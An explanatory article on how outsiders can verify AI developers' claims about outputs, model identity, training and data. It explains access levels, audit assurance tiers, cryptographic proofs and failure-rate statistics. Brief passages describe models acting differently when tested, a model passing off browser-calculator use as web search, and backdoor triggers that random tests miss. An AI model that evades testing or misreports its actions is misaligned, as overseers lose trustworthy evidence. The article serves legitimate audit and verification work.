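# What Outsiders Can Verify About an AI System: Outputs, Training and Data Provenance

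## Who checks what, and with how much access

Outside verification of an AI system checks whether the developer's statements about the system are true. The verifier works outside the developer's organisation and may be an auditing firm, a government institute, a university researcher or a customer. Most such checking still depends on the developer's consent. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed by early December 2026 to hire external auditors before the end of the year, but the pledge remains voluntary. Illinois is the first US state to require yearly independent audits of the developers of the most capable models, according to the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

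A developer might tell a customer, "We tested this model, it is the one you are using, and we did not train it on your data." The first claim is about outputs, and means that someone put questions to the model and the answers met some standard. The second is about identity, and means that the model tested is the same one that now answers the customer. The third combines a claim about training, that the developer can name every run that shaped the model, with a claim about data, that the customer's documents were in none of the collections those runs used.

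Any of the four claims can be false while the rest are true. A developer may carefully test its best model and then serve customers a smaller or more heavily compressed one. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists this substitution among the deviations that users can hardly detect. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that tests of behaviour cannot establish whether the served model is the expected version or whether its later training followed the agreed procedure. Outputs, weights, training logs and data records are each a checkable layer, a part of the system that a verifier can test. A pass on one layer supports a conclusion about another only when further evidence connects the two.

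### What there is to check

A language model is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and training is the automatic procedure that sets them. The developer's computers feed the model an example, measure how far its output is from the wanted one, shift the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeat. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the long opening stage, pre-training, covers billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The report puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Few verifiers could afford to repeat such a run, so checks on training have to work from samples, records or proofs.

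A model's weights are the numbers that training has set. Together with the design of the network, they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the file of weights can copy, run or alter the model, but the file does not list the texts the model was trained on. Some developers publish their weights for download, which makes the model "open-weight". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that full openness would also include the training data, the code and the documentation.

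A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved to a file at a particular moment, as the glossary of the *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) explains. A long training run produces a series of checkpoints, which a verifier can use to test the developer's account of the run at intermediate points, but most developers keep them private. Instella-MoE, an open model with 16 billion parameters (another word for weights), is an exception. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies checkpoints from every major stage of training, along with the code and the data mixtures. The phrase "this model" can also be ambiguous, because a developer may have tested one checkpoint and released another.

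Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. It costs far less than pre-training and can change behaviour a great deal, so a model may differ from the one tested last month under the same name. A statement about training data therefore has to cover the fine-tuning data too. If the developer used distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", the statement may also have to cover the teacher's training data.

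An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's software send inputs to the developer's computers and receive outputs, while the weights stay with the developer. The outputs usually come from a whole system, which includes one or more models, filters that block certain inputs and outputs, and connections to tools such as web search. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, the system built around several models. A verifier who tests through an API is testing the system as it was on the day of the test.

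### Four kinds of access

How much of this a verifier can see depends on the access the developer gives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) uses terms from security and software testing to describe access, and much later work uses some form of them.

Black-box access, which any paying customer has, lets the verifier only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds something more, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), the reasoning text it produced before answering, or a version without safety filters. White-box access lets the verifier inspect the weights and the activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes as it processes an input) and fine-tune the model. Casper and colleagues describe a way to give this access in which the verifier can run any procedure on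 the model but cannot copy the weights. Records access covers training logs, data, code, internal documents and staff. Casper and colleagues call most of this outside-the-box access.

Papers define black-, grey- and white-box access differently, so an audit report that mentions only "grey-box access" leaves unclear what the auditor saw. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count reasoning text and filter-free versions as black-box access. They class some fine-tuning as grey-box, whereas Casper and colleagues class it as white-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines grey-box access as having the logs, prompts and tool records of a deployed system but not seeing the model's internals.

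Access to records is also separate from the levels of access to the model itself. A verifier with the complete weights still lacks the training data, and in Casper and colleagues' scheme even full white-box access does not allow an evaluation of data or methods. Conversely, Charnock and colleagues observe that an evaluator with the full dataset but only black-box access would find it very hard to detect a backdoor, a hidden trigger for unwanted behaviour. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured diminishing returns from deeper access in some tasks. Developers' own teams see the most of the internals, but *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers and users often encounter behaviour that controlled tests do not reveal.

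### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Developers that sign the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code does not specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access to fill this gap.

Access Level 1 is black-box access in the paper's broad sense, which includes checkpoints, reasoning text and versions with the filters off, plus basic information such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the sources excluded from training. The paper matches this level to what the Code calls best practice. Access Level 2 adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, token probabilities and a detailed description of the developer's test methods, and is matched to the state of the art. Access Level 3 adds the activations, the gradients (the signals that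 steer training), a detailed breakdown of the training data and the full internal test reports. It is matched to the Code's "more innovative" methods, and the paper reports no known case, as of January 2026, of an outside evaluator trying white-box access on a closed model. The matching is the paper's own interpretation, and it acknowledges that others may read the Code differently.

Access also includes how much time evaluators get. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with so little time can usually find only the obvious problems.

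*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence a reader may place in an auditor's conclusion, whether about a company or a single model.

| Level | Length and typical access | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Any intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
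| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of logs, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access, training data, continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Wholly new evasion techniques |

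Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers near the frontier and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They judge AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible, but thought that with large investments soon, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, range from $300,000–$600,000 for an AAL-1 audit to several million dollars a year for the top two levels. The audits a developer can buy today therefore rely a good deal on its honesty. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that even these audits have no settled standard of rigour, while proposals to place evaluators inside the companies have already been made.

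### Soundness, completeness and base rates

A check is sound if it rarely passes false statements and complete if it nearly always passes true ones. Improving soundness often reduces completeness, and vice versa. Suppose a verifier re-runs a developer's tests and compares the scores. A model's answers vary from run to run, so the verifier will seldom get exactly the same score, even if the developer is honest. If the verifier insists on an exact match, honest developers fail and the check is incomplete. If the verifier accepts anything within ten points, a developer who inflated the score by eight points passes, and the check is unsound.

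Even with both error rates in hand, a verifier cannot tell what an accusation is worth without a third number, the base rate: how common cheating is to begin with. Take a check that catches 95% of cheats and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest developers, and use it where 1 developer in 100 cheats. Among 10,000 developers, 100 cheat and the check catches 95 of them. The other 9,900 are honest, and the check accuses 99 of those. That makes 194 accusations, of which 95 are right:

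95 ÷ (95 + 99) ≈ 49%

Slightly more than half of the accused developers are innocent. But a pass is very reliable here, because only 5 of the 9,806 developers who pass are cheats, about 1 in 2,000.

If 1 developer in 10 cheated, the same check would be right in 91% of its accusations. Nobody knows the real proportion among AI developers, and it probably differs from one kind of claim to another. It is sensible to treat a single fail as grounds for another check. If a second check were just as accurate and its errors were independent of the first's, an accusation that survived both would be right about 99% of the time. Independence is hard to achieve, because two tests that draw on the same outputs are likely to go wrong on the same models.

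### Mistaken developers and deceptive ones

A false statement may be an honest mistake. An engineer might test the wrong checkpoint, or a filter meant to remove a customer's files might miss some copies. Re-running the developer's own tests is a good way to find such mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), an industry body's account of current practice, lists errors in the original testing and unnoticed bias in the scoring among the problems that replication reveals.

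The same re-run is nearly useless against a developer who trained the model on the test questions, because it will reproduce the inflated score. Sampling has a similar weakness. A verifier who reads one training log in twenty will find careless errors at about the rate they occur, but a developer who wants to hide a training run can leave it out of the logs. Brundage and colleagues likewise say that audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can find errors but are less likely to find fraud, and that an AAL-2 auditor assumes the company is not actively deceiving anyone.

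Anyone citing a catch rate such as the 95% above therefore needs to say whom it applies to. A rate measured on accidental faults, or on cheats who did not know how the check worked, may drop sharply against a developer who has studied the check. A false pass can also happen without a dishonest person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and they may behave differently in each.

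### Commitments, attestation and zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography can offer some protection against deceptive developers without exposing their secrets. The simplest tool is the commitment, a short fingerprint of a file that the developer publishes early so that any later change to the file can be detected. The developer runs the file, such as a list of all its training documents, through a public mathematical function that returns a short string of characters. Changing a single comma in the list gives a different string, and no practical computation could find another list with the same string. If the developer publishes the string in January, a verifier who receives the list in June can recompute the string and compare the two. Cryptographers call such a commitment binding, which *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) defines to mean that the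 developer cannot later pass off different content as what it committed to. Some commitments also let the developer reveal chosen entries and prove that they belong to the list while keeping the rest hidden. These checks establish that the list has not changed since January, but it may already have been false then.

An attestation is a signed statement, often from hardware, that a certain program ran on certain inputs. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that protects the program inside it from the rest of the machine. The chip takes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a secret key. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the expected program. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how to run safety tests inside the sealed area so that outsiders can confirm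 which model was tested and that nobody altered the results.

The verifier still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of the sealed area. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also points out that the signature shows which program ran, but a verifier who has never seen the code can't tell from it whether the program is any good. One remedy is for an auditor to read the code in private and publish a verdict together with the fingerprint, which ties every later attestation of that program to the audit.

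A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a computation was carried out correctly, without revealing anything else about it. The developer rewrites the computation as a very large set of equations linking the input, the weights, every intermediate value and the output. It then answers random challenges, which it would almost certainly fail if any of the equations did not hold. Combined with a commitment to the weights, the proof shows that a given answer came from a given model, without revealing the weights or requiring trust in a chip maker.

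The obstacle is the time developers need to produce a proof. Xia and colleagues report that checking a proof takes between milliseconds and seconds, whereas producing one for a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens takes more than 13 minutes. One step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes to prove, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. The fastest system in their comparison, Attestable, reaches 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one chip. But even a fast proof shows only that the computation someone wrote down as equations was run correctly, so a harmful model can still pass.

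### The checks in order of access

The table lists the checks in order of how much the verifier must see, from least to most, so attestations and proofs are near the top, although they require a lot of work from the developer.

| Check | What the verifier needs | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Reading published documents | The documents | All four, as far as the developer describes them |
| Checking an attestation or a zero-knowledge proof | The signed statement or proof, and a fingerprint to compare it with | Identity, training |
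| Putting test questions to the model | Black-box access | Outputs |
| Comparing the served model's answers with those of the tested model | Black-box access to both | Identity |
| Estimating from behaviour whether a text was in the training data (membership inference) | Black-box access; often token probabilities, which are grey-box | Data |
| Testing without safety filters, reading the reasoning text | Grey-box access | Outputs |
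| Studying activations, fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities | White-box access | Outputs |
| Comparing the weights with those of a suspected parent model | White-box access to both | Training |
| Re-running a piece of the training and comparing the result with the record (replay) | Checkpoints, data, code and logs | Training, data |
| Searching the data, reading internal files, interviewing staff | Records access | Training, data, and how the developer ran its tests |

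## What can be checked from published documents alone

Most developers of leading AI models publish a model card (or system card) with each release, a report that describes the model and gives the results of the developer's tests. Some also publish a technical report on how they built it. Reading these documents is the easiest check and needs no cooperation from the developer. A reader can tell whether a claim is specific enough to test, and whether the published figures agree with one another and with other organisations' findings.

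### How many claims outsiders could test

In *From Claim to Check*, a study for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Chaudhury examined whether outsiders could validate developers' claims using only the information released with them. Chaudhury graded 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model creators on a six-field rubric for reproducibility. About 13 of the claims (21%) were directly verifiable. The others failed mainly because the wording was ambiguous, the developer had only partly described the test procedure, or outsiders lacked access to something the test depended on. A developer can fix the first two problems by writing more, but fixing the third requires sharing something it has withheld.

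Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept. It covered only 61 claims, so the true share could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. A claim counts as verifiable if a verifier could show that it was false, so verifiable claims are not necessarily true.

Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, graded a larger set of 412 claims, from 68 model cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford testing project. Of these claims, 38.1% were well supported and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. Mahule used a different scale from Chaudhury, so the two studies' headline percentages are not comparable.

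Grades like these depend a good deal on the grader. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) scored developers on how they report whether a model's written reasoning reveals what the model is doing. Its five-point scale defines only the two end points, and two of the paper's authors assigned the scores, so a one-point difference between developers means little. A grader may also overlook a disclosure. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) counted 947 different section names across the model cards it examined, and information on how to use a model appeared under 97 of them.

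### What the published scores leave out

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria, such as whether the report gives the exact model version and the number of test questions. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied it to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of their time. At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria at least in part, but no single test came close. The best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19 applicable criteria, counting partial credit. None of the three reports fully described how testers prompted the model, and none specified a result that would have proved its conclusions wrong.

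Such omissions can mislead a reader even when every number is accurate. OpenAI's o3 report listed the same score, 59%, for o3 and its predecessor o1 on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, using a format in which the model picks one right answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later tested both models in a harder format that required finding all the right answers, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The easier format had probably hidden a real improvement in a dangerous skill. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended format, which was published only after the o3 report, but it could have warned readers with a sentence about its choice of format.

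The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and possibly matched them on the rest. The virology comparison favors the model because the experts took the harder version of that test.

A verifier can find some omissions by reading two organisations' documents side by side. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* compares results on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic's testers got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, whereas METR, an independent evaluator, had earlier got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in the company's own tests, a gain one tenth the size of the gap between the testers. Both organisations may have reported honestly, since a score depends on how hard the tester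 works to bring out the model's ability. But a developer arguing that its model is not dangerous benefits from a low score, so it has little reason to try harder. The article also describes how outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods and raised the score on one set of tasks from 5% to 100%.

Readers can compare developers' documents only if the documents report the same measures. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* notes that Anthropic publishes several measures of how well its models' reasoning can be monitored, but defines them differently from other developers. Readers therefore cannot tell from the published scores whose models are easier to monitor.

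### Rewriting a claim so that a stranger can test it

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. STREAM's six categories break those questions down further, and most of them apply to any test with a score. The table applies the categories to a claim from the abstract of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, "achieves performance comparable to leading closed-source models".

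| STREAM category | What the sentence leaves open | A testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Performance at what? | Answering graduate-level science questions |
| Test and scoring | Which test, and what counts as a right answer? | GPQA, a published multiple-choice test; the exact question file; one point per right answer |
| Elicitation | Which version of the model, with what instructions and tools? | The chat checkpoint released in December 2024; a published prompt; no tools |
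| Performance | What score, and how uncertain is it? | The average of ten runs, with its margin of error (DeepSeek's own figure is 59.1%) |
| Baseline | Comparable to which models? | Dated versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given the same questions and prompt |
| Interpretation | How big a gap is still "comparable"? | At most five points below either model; a bigger gap refutes the claim |

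The new claim is that the December 2024 chat checkpoint's average score over ten runs of GPQA, with the published prompt and no tools, is at most five points below the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An outsider could test this without asking DeepSeek what it meant. The test, the score and the two rival models come from DeepSeek's report, while the ten runs and the five-point limit are made up for the example.

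The new claim is also much narrower than the old one. DeepSeek already acknowledges in the body of its report that the model trails both rivals in English factual knowledge and is slightly behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet on engineering tasks. Comparing the abstract with the body is often the quickest check.

Filling in the table can also reveal that a test is too small for the claim. The research group Epoch AI re-ran GPQA on one model from each of eight developers, and its scores have standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points. If two models' scores each have a standard error of about 3 points, their difference has a standard error of about 4 and a 95% margin of roughly 8 points either way, which is too wide to check a five-point limit. The developer could use more questions, or publish each model's answer to every question so that a verifier can compare the models question by question and remove the noise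 from some questions being harder than others. Few developers seem to publish these answers. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), an audit of claims about models shrunk to run more cheaply, found that none of 16 eligible sources had published answers that allowed such a comparison.

Even a rough test is useful if the claim it checks is clear. Epoch AI compared its GPQA results with eight developers' own scores and found no statistically significant difference. The largest gap was 2.8 points.

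Safety claims are harder to rewrite because they usually add a judgement to a measurement. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented but typical example: "Model poses low risk to critical infrastructure per our evaluation". A testable version would have to name the systems at risk, the attacks tried, the testers' qualifications, and the score above which the developer would no longer call the risk low. Even then, a verifier could only confirm that the model scored below that threshold. Whether the threshold is right depends on the developer's reasons for choosing it, and Vishwarupe and colleagues find that developers almost never publish those reasons for their most serious tests.

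Some tests, such as detailed questions about making a pathogen, are too dangerous to publish. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that a confidential panel inspect such tests while the public gets a summary of the methods and results. Under their proposal, a developer that cannot show the material even to a panel may describe the result but not use it as evidence that the model is safe to release. The proposal covers only papers submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, but a reader can apply the same rule to any model card.

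### Checking whether the figures fit together

A verifier can also check published figures against one another. *From Output Quality to Auditability* (2026) gives an invented example in which an AI agent reports that its method scored 58.1 on a mathematics test, up from 52.3. Both scores match the records, but they come from different versions of the test, so they can't be meaningfully compared. A reader who checks the recorded settings finds the mismatch in about three seconds. Re-running the method would take about 40 minutes on a specialised chip and would only confirm the 58.1.

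For claims about training, the most useful check of this kind estimates the amount of computation:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 in the formula is the approximate number of arithmetic operations that training performs per active parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller computations. It counts only active parameters because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion.

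DeepSeek-V3 is two years old, but its technical report gives every figure the calculation needs. DeepSeek states that it pre-trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2.664 million hours of time on Nvidia's H800 chips:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

2.664 million hours × 3,600 ≈ 9.6 billion chip-seconds

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 9.6 billion ≈ 340 trillion operations per second per chip

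An H800 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the chips ran at roughly a third of their peak. That is typical for a large training run, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from other chips. DeepSeek did part of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, where the peak is about twice as high, so the true share of peak is somewhat lower but still believable.

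The check easily catches big mistakes. Someone who used all 671 billion parameters instead of the active 37 billion would get about 6,200 trillion operations per second, six times what the chip can do. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) records a statement that DeepSeek-V3 took "2,788M" chip-hours in total, when DeepSeek's report gives 2.788M. On the 2,048 chips DeepSeek describes, the larger figure would mean about 155 years of training. An automated fact-checker caught this error, but it also flagged the $5.6 million training cost as an outside estimate, although DeepSeek's own report gives $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

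Readers can check the total parameter count by adding up the layers. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) lists the parameters in each: 1.5 billion in the first layer, 0.58 billion in each of the next two, and 11.5 billion in each of the 57 after that. With the final layer, which includes the table that turns the model's calculations back into words, the total is 671 billion. Anyone can also download the weights, which DeepSeek published, and count the parameters directly. There is no comparable file for checking the number of tokens or chip-hours.

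Agreement between published figures is sometimes only weak evidence that they are correct. DeepSeek reports 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, and multiplying that by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly its reported total of 2.664 million chip-hours, so DeepSeek probably calculated one figure from the other. The comparison with the chip's peak speed is more informative because DeepSeek does not control that speed.

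Passing this check shows only that the figures are roughly consistent with each other. If any rate between 20% and 50% of the 16-bit peak counts as believable, the same chip-hours and active parameters are compatible with a true token count anywhere from about 8.5 trillion to 21 trillion. A developer could hide a third of its training data and stay within that range, or use the formula to invent figures that match exactly.

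A pass also doesn't show that the listed runs were the only ones behind the model. DeepSeek states that its total excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also distilled reasoning ability from one of its R1 models into DeepSeek-V3, and its table of training costs has no entry for training that R1 model. DeepSeek disclosed both facts, but the arithmetic would be the same if it had disclosed neither, or if it had left out an entire training run.

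Outsiders cannot do the calculation for most leading closed models because the developers do not publish the inputs. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which set out ways to make developers' claims verifiable, recommended that at least one AI lab estimate the computing power behind a single project in great detail and report what it learned. OpenAI, some of whose staff co-wrote the report, published a summary of it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 13 companies on their disclosures. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the average was 40 out of 100, and six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero for basic information about their models.

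## Testing behaviour by asking: what a clean result proves

A verifier who can learn little from a developer's documents can still question the model and observe what it does. Tlaie and Farrell are sceptical of this kind of outside testing, writing in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) that it mostly relies on "effectively asking a machine whether it is safe". A better test gives the model many chances to produce the unwanted behaviour and counts how often it does, though working out what a count of zero proves takes some arithmetic.

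### Setting up the test

Suppose a developer says its model does not tell people how to make toxic gases. The verifier first has to define the behaviour precisely enough that two people reading the same answer would agree on whether it counts. For example, the verifier should decide in advance whether an answer counts if it refuses but then names the ingredients. The verifier then chooses which population of requests the test should represent, such as questions from ordinary customers or attempts to get round the safeguards, and draws the test questions from it at random.

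The tester should also settle the scoring rules before collecting any answers, because a tester who already knows the total may be tempted to excuse a borderline answer. When there are thousands of answers, another model, called a grader, usually scores them, and a person should check a sample of its scores. If the verifier later finds a mistake in the analysis, the report should give the results both with and without the correction. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) does this for a study at OpenAI, so readers can see that two late corrections made the study's own method look worse.

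The sample size depends on how low a failure rate the claim implies. The final report should state the number of trials and failures, the range of failure rates that fits them, the exact model version, and the prompts, tools and computing budget.

### The rule of three

Suppose the model answers 3,000 questions without a failure. Its true failure rate may be zero, or it may be low enough that the test happened to miss it. If the rate is p, the model passes one trial with probability 1 − p and passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that probability to 5%:

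(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a verifier who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. At any higher rate, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. At that limit, a service that answers 10 million queries a day could still fail 10,000 times a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the verifier would need 30 million clean trials.

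Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such a result to ask how many patients the trial followed, for how long, and how thoroughly the researchers looked for the effect. The last question applies to graders too. A grader that randomly misses one in five bad answers raises the limit only from 0.1% to 0.125%. But if it never recognises a certain kind of bad answer, the test puts no limit on how often that kind occurs.

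The trials also have to be independent. If the 3,000 trials are really 100 questions asked 30 times each, and failure depends mainly on the question, the limit is closer to 3% than to 0.1%. Repeats are still useful, because a question that gets a safe answer the first time may get a harmful one later. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) warns that a few samples can give a false sense of security about how a model handles a particular prompt.

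The rule also works for subgroups, using the subgroup's own count. If only 150 of the 3,000 questions are in Welsh, the limit for Welsh questions is 2%. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the overall limit to about 0.16%. A developer who fixes that failure needs to test the new version on new questions before claiming the 0.1% limit, because the fix may work only on the question that exposed the problem.

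### Inputs like the ones tested

The 0.1% limit applies only to the population the questions came from. If the verifier tested short, polite questions in English, the result doesn't show how the model treats a user who pastes in a long document or argues with it for an hour.

One remedy is to test on real conversations. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues took conversations that ChatGPT users had with an earlier model, removed the last reply, and had the new model write it instead. A grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies, and after release the researchers compared those rates with the rates in live use. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator and presents this as a web search.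 The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, a factor of 21, mainly because the test set-up differed from the live service.

The method also showed no overall advantage over assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. But it did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, which are the ones a verifier most needs to know about.

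Outsiders do not have OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues ran 100,000 of these through each of three models, and the average error was a factor of 2.44, against 1.75 with recent private data. The WildChat test correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time. An outsider could probably use it to refute a published rate wrong by a factor of ten, but not one wrong by a factor of two. WildChat may work less well for other developers' models, since its users were all talking to ChatGPT. The study did not check whether it works for agents.

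Even very large samples miss rare behaviour. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues calculated that about 700,000 samples would reveal any kind of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to look for, provided it was more common than 0.003%. The rule of three would give 0.0004%, but they assumed that an audit needs at least ten examples to notice a new pattern, and they allowed for up to ten unknown patterns at once. At 10 million messages a day, a misbehaviour just under the 0.003% threshold would occur nearly 300 times a day. They also assumed that the audit never misses a pattern that appears ten times. They could hardly test this because they had only one real example of a new misbehaviour.

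### Hidden triggers

Some failures depend on one particular input. Suppose a model writes sabotaged code only when the request contains a certain six-digit number, and each test request contains a random one. Each trial then has a one-in-a-million chance of meeting the trigger, and the chance that 3,000 trials meet it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.3%

| Clean trials | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Failures a day this allows at 10 million queries | Chance of meeting a one-in-a-million trigger |
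|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 | 0.03% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.3% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 | 26% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 10 | 95% |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 | almost 100% |

Random testing cannot feasibly find a longer trigger, such as a string of twelve lower-case letters, because there are about 95 million billion possible strings. Some backdoors are also built so that no efficient test can find them.

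The rule of three still holds in this example, because the failure rate on random requests is below 0.1%. But anyone who knows the number can make the model fail every time. A clean random test is therefore much better evidence against accidental faults than against planted ones.

Red teaming means searching for inputs that make the model fail. It finds more failures than random sampling, but "finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability" (*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, 2026). Red teaming doesn't give a failure rate because testers choose inputs that are likely to cause failures.

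Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues combine the two approaches in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026). Their program turns random numbers into prompts by a fixed recipe, which determines how likely each prompt is. It keeps the prompts that got the worst answers, makes small changes to the numbers behind them, and keeps a new prompt only if its answer is at least as bad as the current cut-off. Then it raises the cut-off and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, the prompts left after three rounds represent about one in a thousand of the original population, so the program can track the probability of such bad answers while it searches.

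The method needs only black-box access and, in some cases, as few as 200 queries. The researchers used it to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers. But the method combines tokens in ways that few users would, and Eshra and colleagues say that their figures do not estimate rates in real use. The search also depends on some answers being slightly worse than others. If the trigger is a six-digit number, a guess with one wrong digit gets a normal answer, which gives the search no sign that it is close.

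### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict from a small test how bad the worst question in a much larger set would be. They measured each question's elicitation probability, which is how often the model would give a harmful answer if asked the same question repeatedly. This gives more information than recording only whether a question produced a harmful answer, because many questions that seem to produce none have a small chance of doing so.

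The highest elicitation probability in a set of questions tends to rise as the set grows. If p is the highest probability among n questions, then −ln p shrinks by roughly the same factor each time n grows tenfold. The method fits this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extends it to larger sets.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst of 100 questions gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and the worst of 1,000 gets one once in 1,000 tries. If p is the probability of a harmful answer to the worst question, −ln p has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, three quarters of its earlier value. If it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in questions, it will reach 3.9 at 100,000 questions. The worst of those questions is then forecast to get a harmful answer about 2% of the time, or once in 50 tries, although no question in the test came close to that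 rate.

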